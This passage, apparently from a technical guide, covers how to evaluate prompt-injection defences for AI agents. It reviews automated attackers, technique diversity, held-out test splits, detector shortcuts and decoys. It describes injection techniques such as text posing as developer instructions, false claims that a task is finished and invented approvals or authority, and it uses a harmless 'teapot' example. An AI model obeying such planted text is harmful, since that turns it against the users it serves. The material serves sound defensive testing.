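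Contestants also reuse attacks that work. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), variants of one technique, text made to look like the developer's instructions, broke every model and produced every type of forbidden behaviour. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) identifies a group of 63 nearly identical submissions that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and against 9 models. But contests are becoming more frequent and realistic. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan's public contest ran repeatedly between late 2025 and August 2026, and a three-week bounty now pays for attacks on production agents.

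### More attacks, weaker training

Developers also use attacks to train defences, so it matters in practice whether a large set of attacks contains many techniques or only a few. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker that breaks more tasks also produces better training material. They ran PISmith and RL-Hammer, the attacker built by Wen and colleagues, on 560 pairs of user task and attacker goal from AgentDyn. They collected each attacker's successful injections, trained the agent to resist each collection, and tested it on 40 pairs from AgentDojo.

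PISmith appeared to be a much better attacker than RL-Hammer against the small model Qwen3-4B. It broke 68.75% of the training pairs at least once and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The two were closer on Llama-3.1-8B, where PISmith broke 27.32% of the pairs and RL-Hammer broke 25.18%.

The agents then faced three attacks not used in their training. One was a fixed attack that imitates the markers separating the parts of a conversation. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, rewrote their injections up to about 250 times per pair. The table shows how many of the 40 pairs were hijacked by the most successful attack against each agent. "Imitation" means training the agent to act on attacked data as it had acted on clean data. "Reinforcement" means letting the agent act and rewarding it for finishing the user's task without serving the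 attacker. The last column shows results for a third attacker, designed by He and colleagues to look for new techniques.

| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

In the first row, the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection had a worst-case attack success rate of 47.5%, against 27.5% for the other agent. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that PISmith's collection gave the weaker agent in three of the four settings, but two of those three differences are only one or two pairs, and in the fourth setting PISmith's agent was better by one pair. The results are good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee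 a stronger agent, but much weaker evidence that PISmith's attacks are generally worse for training, partly because the sample is small (see the later section on uncertainty).

### How an attacker gets stuck

He et al. attribute the result partly to mode collapse, in which a trained model settles on a narrow set of outputs. An attacker model earns a reward each time it hijacks the agent. If its first successful attacks include the claim that the user's task is finished, training makes that claim more likely in the next batch, where it succeeds again. Eventually nearly every attempt contains it. Trying other techniques would replace reliable rewards with attempts that mostly fail, so training that rewards only success discourages the model from finding a second one.

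Collapse can also happen early. Yin and colleagues found that, against a strong defence, an attacker may succeed so rarely that it copies the accidental features of its few successes and stops exploring before it has learned anything useful. PISmith therefore rewards varied word choice while successes are rare, then largely withdraws that reward once attacks start to work. This gets the attacker past the early difficulty but doesn't encourage it to look for a second technique after finding one.

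OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes the same problem in earlier automated attackers, which tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce novel attacks that didn't work. It introduced *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which gave an attacker extra reward for attacks that differed from its earlier ones, but measuring that difference is difficult.

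An attack generator can score well on measures of variety that compare texts while making only superficial changes, as RL-Hammer did. Without a reward for variety, a model rated the similarity of its attacks at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wen and colleagues then rewarded RL-Hammer for sharing fewer words and phrases between attacks. A standard measure of overlap fell from 0.56 to 0.02, and attack success stayed at 100%, but when they read the attacks, they found that RL-Hammer had changed capital letters and swapped words. Similarity in meaning rose from 0.65 to 0.72 under this training. When the reward was instead based on meaning, using numerical representations of whole texts, RL-Hammer put an irrelevant question in front of each attack and kept the same core.

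A harmless example shows why comparing texts fails. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a soup recipe, and a tester wants a note on the recipe page to make the agent end its summary with the word "teapot".

| Note | Content | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| A | Claims that the summary is finished and the next job is to add "teapot" | Claiming the task is done |
| B | Makes the same claim in capitals, after a question about the weather | Claiming the task is done |
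| C | Claims that the site's house style ends every summary with "teapot" | Inventing a rule |

A program that compares characters or words would find notes A and B very different. Note C shares "summary" and "teapot" with A, and in real attacks, shared details such as an email address or account number can dominate the comparison. But a defence trained only to detect claims that a task is finished would stop A and B and could still let C through.

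### Rewarding new techniques

PIPETTE's attacker gets an extra reward for a successful attack whose technique is missing from its earlier successes. He and colleagues measure this in several steps:

1. A small language model reads each successful attack and explains how it redirects the agent, leaving out the particular task. An attack that combines techniques gets several explanations.
2. A program turns each explanation into a list of numbers, x, that represents its meaning. It then looks for 32 recurring components, the dictionary D, so that each explanation is roughly a mixture of only a few of them: x ≈ Dγ, where most entries of γ are zero.
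3. For a new attack, the program picks the components that best reconstruct its explanation. A second language model grades how fully those components account for the attack. The grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the explainability score.
4. The extra reward is S × (1 − explainability score), where S is 1 if the attack hijacked the agent and 0 if it failed.

If an attack succeeds and has an explainability score of 0.9, meaning the dictionary explains 0.9 of it, the extra reward is 0.1. With a score of 0.2, the extra reward is 0.8. A strange text that fails gets no reward, so the attacker has no incentive to write gibberish. The program rebuilds the dictionary at intervals and keeps the old entries, so the extra reward for a new technique shrinks once the attacker has used it for a while, and returning to an old technique doesn't bring the reward back.

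He and colleagues used the same score to check for mode collapse. For successive points in training, they built a dictionary from each attacker's successful attacks up to that point and scored how well it explained the unseen attack that imitates conversation markers. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two points, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. On Llama-3.1-8B, RL-Hammer's levelled off near 0.35 and PIPETTE's reached 0.77.

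These scores depend on a language model's judgement, which He and colleagues didn't validate against human labels. An attacker could in principle exploit this grader too, by writing attacks that draw unusual explanations without using a new technique. The hijacking results in the table above matter more because they don't depend on the grader. In those results, PIPETTE's collection produced the strongest agent in all four settings.

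Extra training could account for some of PIPETTE's success in that comparison. Its attacker trained on 12 task pairs at each step, while the other two trained on 4. Over 250 steps, that makes 3,000 visits to task pairs for PIPETTE's attacker and 1,000 for each of the others, with only 560 different pairs available. He and colleagues acknowledge that the attackers differed in sampling and in the size of their collections, and they don't claim that low coverage of techniques is the only cause of the weaker results.

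### What the finished defence achieved

Even when trained on better attacks, an agent can learn to stop working whenever it sees suspicious text. Imitation training on PIPETTE's attacks left only one or two of the 40 pairs vulnerable, but it cut Llama-3.1-8B's benign utility from 40.21% to 29.90%.

In PIPETTE's own defence training, the agent reasons through two checks before it acts. It looks for attempts to redirect it in the latest tool output, and it confirms that each planned action serves the user's request. Training also gives feedback on individual words. A program compares how likely each word would be if the agent had been told to ignore the injection with how likely it would be if the agent had been told to obey it, and favours words that are more likely in the first case. This lets training correct the point where a run went wrong, which a single pass or fail mark for the whole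 run can't do.

The finished defence kept benign utility at 41.24% on Llama-3.1-8B and slightly raised it on Qwen3-4B, from 61.86% to 64.95%, or three more tasks out of 97. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against both models. Searches that revised their attacks did somewhat better:

| Agent | Original model (TAP / genetic search) | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE |
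|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% / 17.5% | 2.5% / 12.5% | 0% / 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40% / 70% | 15% / 30% | 2.5% / 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 50% / 92.5% | 5% / 10% |

The earlier defences are Meta-SecAlign for Llama and SecOPD for Qwen. GPT-OSS-20B comes with its own defence, Instruction Hierarchy, which trains a model to prioritise developer and user instructions over outside text. The comparison therefore has no undefended version of GPT-OSS-20B. PIPETTE's gains on Qwen3.6-27B came with a drop in utility under attack, from 97.5% to between 87.5% and 90%. The table also omits Qwen3-4B, which had the largest gap between PISmith and RL-Hammer, because He and colleagues ran these searches against the complete defence only on the other three models.

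The 40 pairs were chosen because simple attacks had already broken them on undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates apply to known weak spots, not to AgentDojo as a whole. The searches used a 4-billion-parameter attacker with about 250 attempts per pair, and a stronger attacker or more attempts might succeed more often. AgentDyn extends AgentDojo, with some of the same tools and similar attacker goals, so training and testing were more alike than the two names suggest, although no task appeared in both. PIPETTE attacks the original agent once and trains it once, so it can't find weaknesses that appear only after training.

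GPT-Red instead discourages repetition by training against several defending models that learn at the same time, so a trick stops working once they learn to resist it. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, one category of attack. That test used new scenarios but the same attacker that GPT-5.6 Sol was trained against, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the model resists techniques that GPT-Red doesn't use.

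### Techniques that recur across applications

Counting techniques is most useful if the same ones work in different applications, and the AgentBeats contest of March and April 2026 provides some evidence that they do. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports that entrants submitted 21 attacking and 20 defending programs, all running on gpt-oss-20b. The programs competed in 21 scenarios that the organisers had withheld during development. The attacks combined programs designed by people with text written by a language model.

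*Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* analyses 1,433 winning attacks from a contest that Lambda, which sells computing power for AI, ran with a group at UC Berkeley. Lambda sorted the attacks into ten clusters. Four of them contained 664 attacks (46%) and covered 14 of the 21 scenarios. The attacks in one of these four invented prior approvals, and they worked on both an agent that approves expenses and one that reorders industrial supplies. The other six clusters were each concentrated in a single scenario.

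Some techniques recur, but a tester can't assume that all do. All the defending programs used the same model, so the four clusters may reflect that model's particular weaknesses. Lambda had not released the dataset or its full analysis when it published these figures, so outsiders couldn't check where it drew the boundaries between clusters.

Attacks from three different clusters succeeded against an agent that sorts email. A thousand more attacks from one cluster would not have tested the other two. Some techniques work only in combination. In a scenario where the agent decides whether to accept a research paper, a polite argument failed, and so did a bare claim that the rules had changed. The attack succeeded when it combined that claim with a plausible reason and a named authority.

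Wording still affects whether an attack succeeds. About 9% of the winning attacks had a near-duplicate that failed, sometimes with only one word changed. A tester therefore needs to keep near-duplicates when calculating attack success, even though they add nothing to a count of techniques.

### Counting techniques

No standard procedure exists, but these studies suggest one that a small team could follow.

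1. Remove near-duplicates from a copy of the collection. First replace names, addresses, amounts and the attacker's goal with neutral placeholders, and ignore capital letters and punctuation. Otherwise two uses of one template can look different merely because the tasks differ. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* linked attacks whose numerical representations had a similarity above 0.8 and treated each connected group as one cluster. That method can chain together attacks that have little in common, since A may resemble B and B resemble C when A doesn't resemble C. It is worth reading the two least similar members of every large group.

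2. Group the remaining attacks by mechanism. A language model can write a task-free explanation of each one, as in PIPETTE, and a program can group the explanations. An attack may belong to several groups. The tester should fix the level of detail in advance, with a written definition and a borderline example for each technique, because "inventing authority" could be one technique or five. PIPETTE's 32 components and Lambda's ten clusters are not comparable counts.

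3. Have people label a sample. Two people should work separately from the written definitions, without seeing the program's groups. The sample should include small groups and doubtful cases as well as typical attacks. If the two often disagree, the definitions need work. If they agree with each other but not with the program, the program's groups are wrong.

4. Plot the number of techniques found so far against the number of attacks generated, with a separate line for each source. Duplicates count on the horizontal axis, since the tester paid for them too.

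With invented numbers, the last step might give this:

| Attacks generated | Techniques from a trained attacker | Techniques from contestants |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 6 |
| 500 | 5 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 14 |
| 4,000 | 6 | – |

The trained attacker's last 3,000 attacks added one technique. The Good–Turing estimate helps decide whether to generate more. The chance that the next attack uses a new technique is roughly the number of techniques seen exactly once, divided by the number of attacks. If three of the contestants' 14 techniques appeared only once in 1,000 attacks, the chance is about 0.3%. The formula assumes that the source of the attacks isn't changing, so it works poorly for an attacker that is still in training.

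The number of techniques can overstate a collection's variety if one technique dominates. Suppose a collection has ten techniques, with 91% of its attacks using the first and 1% using each of the others. The effective number of techniques, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, is 1/(0.91² + 9 × 0.01²), or about 1.2. A defence could block the first technique, fail against all the others and still have an attack success rate of only 9%. Reporting attack success separately for each technique would expose the failure. The next section covers dividing attacks into training and test sets, which requires the same groups.

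A flat line means that one source has run out of new techniques, but many others may remain to be found. RL-Hammer's coverage levelled off while its dictionary still explained only about a fifth of an unseen attack. At that point, changing the source makes more sense than continuing to run it. Retraining the same source can also help, since Wen and colleagues found that RL-Hammer could settle on a different technique when trained again from a different random starting point.

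## Holding out attack wording

A simple random split, with 90% of the attacks used to build the defence and 10% to test it, usually gives a score that is far too high, because generated attacks come in families of similar versions. If a language model has written ten versions of every attack, a test attack is new to the defence only if the other nine versions are also in the test portion. The chance of that is about 0.1⁹, or one in a billion.

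Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, measured the effect on a synthetic collection of 5,441 attacks and harmless prompts. A small text classifier trained on a random split reached 100% accuracy in all three training runs. About 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. Akhi then kept three types of attack out of training: encoded text, instructions split into pieces for the model to join, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%. A classifier that labeled every prompt an attack would have scored 66% on the same test.

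Most of the new errors came from encoded attacks. The classifier caught only 18% of them, compared with 88% of the split attacks. It caught every attack of the familiar types, even though Akhi had kept those sentences out of training too. In this case, new wording alone did not lower the detection rate, and the drop caused by a new attack type depended heavily on the type.

### What to withhold

Material is held out if no person or system involved in building, training or tuning the defence has had access to it. A tester can hold out anything from single texts to whole datasets, and each choice supports a different claim.

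| Withheld | What stays familiar | Claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Exact strings | Rewordings of the same attacks | The defence has done more than memorise texts |
| Paraphrases (all versions of an attack together) | Templates and techniques | It handles further attacks from the same mould |
| Templates | Techniques | It recognises a known technique in a new sentence pattern |
| Techniques | The writing model and its habits | It resists a way of persuading that it has not met |
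| Attack-writing models | The designer's instructions and scenarios | It does not depend on one model's style |
| Whole datasets | Whatever separate projects happen to share | It works on material that other people collected and formatted |

The rows run roughly from easiest to hardest. Akhi's follow-up tests show the difference between a template and a technique. Adding 24 encoded and split attacks to the training data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test containing the rest of them. The encoded attacks combined six opening phrases with five encodings, so the classifier might have memorised stock phrases. To check this, Akhi drew the 24 examples from some of the phrases and encodings and tested on the others. The classifier still caught every attack, but it had learned the types too broadly. On prompts with entirely new encodings, it flagged 91% of the harmless ones, compared with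 8% before training on the 24 examples.

A withheld technique can also be an easy test. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attacks that make a model reveal its developer's instructions. When the researchers left out one of four attack families at a time, the detector caught 99.98% of the attacks in the missing family on average, with no false alarms. In *BASIS* (2026), detectors trained on any one of six template attacks separated the other five from clean text almost perfectly. The leakage attacks all have the same goal, and the six templates overlap, since one is a combined attack, so a detector may succeed by recognising what the withheld attacks share with the ones it has seen.

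It is therefore important to say how a withheld technique differs from those used in development. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tested a detector that searches for telltale patterns. The detector caught about 92% of attacks that openly tell the model to disregard its instructions, but only about 35% to 45% of indirect injections that read like ordinary requests. If every technique in a collection uses open commands, withholding one of them reveals little about the less obvious attacks.

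Attack-writing models need their own row because each model has recognisable habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five language models had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and over 90% of the time even after another model had rephrased or translated the texts. Paraphrasing the test attacks therefore doesn't remove the original model's habits. Four sizes of the same model were harder to tell apart (59.8% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing), so withholding a whole model family is safer than withholding one size.

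Withholding whole datasets is useful because even a new author may follow the old project's conventions. Akhi tested the classifier on a small public dataset of attacks written by people, and it caught 22% of them. A similar classifier trained on other examples from that dataset caught 98%.

### Applications and injection points

The application, the injection point and the attack can vary separately. A tester can plant a familiar attack in an unfamiliar application, or a new attack in the same inbox as before. If a defence trained on email and calendar attacks also works in a payroll system, that result supports a claim about new applications but provides little evidence about new techniques.

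In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector on general text and tested it on newly written attacks that used the vocabulary of four fields. It caught at least 99% of the attacks in medical, legal and financial vocabulary, but only 43.5% of those in programming vocabulary. An average over the four fields would hide the weak result on programming attacks, which matters most to somebody building a coding agent.

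If attacks always appear in the same place, their position can be enough to identify them. Akhi put both attacks and harmless instructions inside a quoted document and after it, so a rule based on position alone was right only 54.4% of the time on those prompts. Sakib and colleagues found that models can respond very differently to the same text depending on whether it appears in a tool's output or its description. A test that holds out tool descriptions as an injection point needs to report those results separately from results for new wording in familiar places.

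A tester can label every attack with its technique, template, writing model, dataset, application and injection point, then check with a few lines of code which of these a proposed split actually withholds.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) withheld whole datasets from a pool of 18 public ones, which together contain about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. Only three contain indirect injections. The others contain jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), harmful requests, attempts to extract a password, or ordinary text such as emails from the energy company Enron. The results therefore concern detectors of malicious text in general, of which indirect injection is one kind.

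Fomin's main detector is a linear probe. When a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and converts the total into a score for how likely the text is to be malicious. Training the probe means finding good weights.

The ordinary way to evaluate such a probe is five-fold cross-validation. The tester shuffles all the texts into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Every dataset then appears on both sides. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, or LODO, the probe never sees any text from the dataset that will test it. If D₁ to D_K are the datasets and D is all of them together, the result for dataset i is

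LODOᵢ = Metric(f trained on D without Dᵢ, tested on Dᵢ)

where f is the detector and the metric can be any measure of performance. Fomin merged two small and large password datasets for this purpose, which left 17 rounds of training and testing.

The main metric is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of attacks caught against the false positive rate at every threshold. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless texts score 0.6 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in three of the four pairs, all except the attack at 0.4 and the harmless text at 0.6, so the AUC is 0.75.

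| Model supplying the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset withheld | Published gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The rounded figures in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points.) A fall from 0.996 to 0.912 means that the share of pairs in the wrong order rises 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%.

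Some of that rise may come from pooling scores across rounds. Fomin pooled them because six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so those datasets have no AUC of their own. Each round trains a new probe, and some probes may give higher scores than others. But pooling can't be the whole explanation. In each of the six datasets that contain both kinds of text, a single probe produces all the scores, and AUC on Llama still ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

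The drop also varied widely between datasets. On one, the Llama probe's accuracy was 94.5% with training texts from the same source and 69.1% without them. On another, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, which sit in tool outputs, while a probe using Qwen-3.5-2B's activations caught none. A developer therefore can't predict performance on new data by subtracting the average drop from a cross-validation score.

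### Measuring shortcuts

Fomin suspected that the probes relied on shortcuts, features that separate attacks from harmless text in one dataset but have no necessary connection with being an attack. If all the Enron emails are harmless, for example, a probe can learn to pass anything that looks like an Enron email. The datasets were easy to recognise. A classifier using features of the activations identified the right one of 18 in 96.6% of cases, compared with about 5.6% for random guessing. Single-class datasets like Enron are only part of the problem, because five datasets with a reasonable mixture of attacks and harmless text still had an accuracy gap of 12.5 points.

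To find individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. The measure, coefficient retention, compares a feature's weight in the full detector with its weight when one dataset is missing:

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j after training on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset i. The minimum comes from the dataset whose removal lowers the weight most. If a feature's weight is 2.0 with all the data, stays near 1.9 in most rounds and falls to 0.1 when one dataset is left out, its retention is 0.05. A negative value means the feature has switched from counting as evidence of an attack to counting as evidence against one.

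Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. By that standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama (28%) were shortcuts, and the figure for Gemma was 44%. These figures depend on the cut-off. Llama's would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 shortcuts appeared much more often in attacks than in harmless text, so simply checking how well each feature separated the two would not have identified them as shortcuts.

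A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. If only one dataset contains a certain type of attack, a feature that correctly detects that type will also lose its weight when the dataset is left out. Mosscap supplied nearly all the password-extraction attacks and accounted for six of the low-retention features, some of which may be valid detectors of password extraction.

Fomin tried seven remedies. The table shows how much each changed the overall result on withheld datasets.

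| Remedy | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Training against a second model that guesses the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting texts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| The same with the square root of the size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing attacks and harmless texts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
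| Setting 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None came close to closing the gap. Removing the 16 directions was the most informative failure. It improved results on one dataset of injected emails by 21.4 points and worsened them on InjecAgent by 34.4, whereas removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Fomin concludes that the information identifying a dataset partly overlaps with the information identifying an attack, so crudely removing the first damages the second.

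The evidence for the gap is much stronger than the evidence for its cause. When Fomin deleted the 14 shortcuts from the Llama detector, AUC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features could replace them. So Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Withholding entire categories of attack lowered the pooled AUC by a further 2.8 points, but accuracy on indirect injections fell only from 62.3% to 61.6%. For indirect injection, a new dataset of a familiar type was therefore about as hard as a new type. Accuracy already differed widely between datasets in that category, with 98.9% on InjecAgent and 63.1% on BIPIA, a collection of attacks in emails, code and tables.

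### AgentRedBench's three kinds of withheld attack

AgentRedBench, the set of 215 scenarios in 24 business applications, comes with a detector whose evaluation is a good example of separate held-out tests. Dingeto and Leeney trained the detector, a small classifier called AgentRedGuard, to check each tool output for attacks before the agent reads it. Its training data came from runs of the benchmark and included 660 outputs that contained attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all of these attacks.

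| New to the detector | Attacks caught | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|
| Four applications (Slack, Linear, Salesforce, Google Calendar) | 99.2% | 133 |
| Attack type: planting a link in the agent's reply | 87.0% | 146 |
| Attack type: changing the content of a message | 88.6% | 176 |
| Attack type: changing the recipient | 81.7% | 338 |
| Attacks written by GPT-5.4-mini | 85.5% | 269 |
| Attacks written by Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0% | 90 |

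For the rows on attack types, the researchers trained three more versions of the detector, each with one attack type left out of its training data. The main version flagged none of 110 harmless outputs. It also caught 88.2% of injections in chained attacks, where text in one application leads the agent to act in another, although its training data contained no chained attacks. These results are strong compared with those of ready-made detectors, the best of which caught 9.8% of the 133 attacks.

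The withheld attacks are less independent of the other attacks than the table suggests. Dingeto and Leeney chose a small classifier partly because the attacks "share repeated surface signatures", such as audit-log markers, governance footers and invented compliance domains. Two of their published examples, one in Salesforce and one in Gmail, use the same made-up compliance name in email addresses. Only the Salesforce attacks were withheld, so the detector could already have seen some of their signatures in Gmail. The 99.2% result is good evidence that AgentRedGuard works in applications it hasn't seen, but weak evidence that it would catch attacks without these signatures.

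The new attacker models had much in common with the old ones too. Every attacker in the pipeline reads the same written definitions of the attack types and revises its work using a judge's feedback. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash also wrote for 96 of the original 215 scenarios, spread over all 24 applications. Each scenario's definition of success names a specific link, address or code that the agent has to reproduce, so a new attacker was likely to include a string that the detector may already have seen in training. Given this overlap, a fall to between 85% and 90% is quite large, and a new attacker with new scenarios might well cause a larger one.

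The table also doesn't show how much of the fall came from the new attackers, because the test that introduced them also used different scenarios. That test used mostly familiar applications, and the test with new applications used familiar attackers, so no test made both new.

Dingeto and Leeney also describe a failure that their own held-out set didn't reveal. They built a version of the detector that read the user's request along with the tool output, and it caught every withheld attack with no false alarms. They then swapped the requests. The detector flagged 80% of harmless outputs when the accompanying request came from an attack scenario, and it caught only 60% of attacks when the request came from a harmless one. It had partly learned which collection each request belonged to. The new applications did nothing to expose this, because the requests still came from the same two collections.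 (A later section covers tests for such learned cues.)

In their headline result, attack success fell from about 87% to 11% with the detector in place. Those runs replayed successful attacks from the same 215 scenarios that supplied the training data, so they mostly measure how the detector performs on scenarios it was trained on.

### An example with 1,200 attacks

A test can introduce a new attack-writing model and a new technique together and still measure their effects separately. In this invented example, four language models, A to D, each write 50 wordings for each of six techniques, for a total of 4 × 6 × 50 = 1,200 attacks. The tester withholds every attack that model D wrote and every attack that uses the sixth technique.

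| | Techniques 1 to 5 | Technique 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Models A, B and C | 750 for development | 150 with only the technique new |
| Model D | 250 with only the model new | 50 with both new |

The 750 wordings have to cover training and the choice of thresholds. The tester should also set aside some of them, say ten from each of the 15 combinations of model and technique, as a baseline in which only the wording is new. This leaves 600 for building the defence. Without the baseline, a score of 60% on model D's attacks could mean either that the defence does poorly against attacks from an unfamiliar model or that it does poorly in general.

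Four detectors with the same baseline might then produce these detection rates:

| Detector | Only wording new (150) | Only model new (250) | Only technique new (150) | Both new (50) | All 450 with a new model or technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 98% | 96% | 94% | 94% | 95.1% |
| Q | 98% | 60% | 94% | 58% | 71.1% |
| R | 98% | 96% | 40% | 38% | 70.9% |
| S | 98% | 92% | 90% | 46% | 86.2% |

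Detector P transfers well to this author and this technique. Q probably relies on how models A, B and C write, and its developer should collect attacks from more authors. R has learned the five techniques and should be trained on examples of others. Q and R have almost identical averages, so anyone who saw only the last column would think they had the same weakness.

S's results are the most misleading. It scores 46% when both the model and the technique are new, far below the 84% expected from adding its separate losses of six points with a new model and eight with a new technique. A plausible explanation is that S recognises attacks by either a familiar style or a familiar technique and fails when it has neither. S would score 90% or better on separate tests like those of AgentRedBench, which would not reveal this drop.

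The group in which both the model and the technique are new is also the smallest. If S catches 23 of its 50 attacks, its true rate on such attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 60%. The 50 wordings also come from only one new model and one new technique. Model D may happen to write like model A, or the sixth technique may be unusually easy to catch. Repeating the test with each of the 24 combinations of model and technique held out in turn would address both problems, because every attack would then be in this group exactly once. The 24 rounds of training might take an afternoon for a small classifier but may be impractical for a large agent. Six rounds that cover every technique once and every model at least once would be a reasonable compromise.

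All these rates need a false positive rate beside them, measured on harmless texts held out in the same way. One public detector in Akhi's test caught every attack but also flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts.

### Carrying out the split

The tester has to assign each original attack to development or testing before generating variants of it, and each variant has to stay in the same set as its original. Shire and Kim enforced this rule for every paraphrase and disguised version in their collection. Splitting the attacks afterwards can work only if the tester has recorded which original each variant came from.

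Different people and models should write the development attacks and the test attacks, and those writing the test attacks shouldn't see the development ones. Ideally, they should also work from their own scenarios and their own description of each technique, since shared instructions were one of AgentRedBench's weaknesses. The choice of paraphrasing model also matters. Shire and Kim used GPT-4o-mini to produce extra attacks from templates, and all the detectors they trained did better on the template-derived part of the test than on the part from real sources, so they report the real-source score as their main result.

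The next step is to search for near-duplicates between the two sides. Comparing strings catches copies, but it can miss nearly every rewording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for reworded programming problems in the training data of an open language model. No single standard data-cleaning method removed more than 6.5% of those they found. They also trained a model on rewordings of half the puzzles in a reasoning benchmark, and the model's accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. If the same is true of injection tests, a leak of some test attacks can raise the score on the others too, and deleting only the leaked attacks from the test afterwards won't correct the result.

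It therefore makes sense to search by meaning as well as by string. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two language models, describes a search that combines both, and notes that comparing numerical representations of meaning finds paraphrases but can confuse similar style with similar content. Attacks written by one model almost all have a similar style, so somebody has to read the closest pairs. Replacing names, addresses and goals with placeholders first, as when counting techniques, makes real matches easier to see. When a match turns up, it is better to delete the development copy, because that leaves the test set unchanged.

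The harmless texts need the same search. Fomin found that 10.5% of texts had an exact duplicate in another dataset, and all of these were harmless. However, a developer who builds on another company's language model usually can't search its training data for leaks, and that data may well include public attack collections.

The developer freezes the whole defence, including its prompts, model version and every threshold, before anyone runs the test. Thresholds need particular care because the best value can vary widely. Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times from different random starting points, and the best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. In Fomin's study, the best threshold for a withheld dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Anyone who picks the threshold after seeing the test scores is tuning the defence on the test set, even if that set was never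 used for training.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set a threshold for each of three public detectors so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts in one familiar dataset, then kept that threshold for every other dataset. A search had found no near-duplicates between the sources. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the type of attack. Shire and Kim also published checksums of their test files. These short codes change if anyone alters the data, so others can confirm that the test set stayed the same.

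Then the tester runs the test once and reports the results for every group, including the poor ones. If the developers use the failures to improve the defence, those attacks become development data, and the next claim about unseen attacks has to be tested on new ones. A later section covers secrecy and repeated use of a test set.

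## Building decoys

Shire and Kim trained a detector that flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts and 38% of harmless prompts that discuss security or resemble instructions. The detector and its threshold were the same in both tests, so a developer could honestly publish either number as the detector's false positive rate.

The first number is low because attacks differ from ordinary text in many ways. If the harmless half of a test consists of recipes and business emails, a detector can separate the halves by topic, tone, layout or a single word such as "instructions". Biswas ran into this problem with a detector trained on prompts typed directly to a model. Given realistic documents, it flagged nearly all the harmless ones because it had learned to recognise a kind of text rather than an attack. Shire and Kim's crudest detector, a list of suspicious phrases, caught only 3.5% of attacks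 and raised no false alarms on ordinary prompts, but it flagged 23% of the harmless prompts about security.

A decoy is a harmless input that resembles an attack. Testers use decoys to measure over-defence, which means blocking or ignoring harmless content because it looks like an attack.

### Four kinds of decoy

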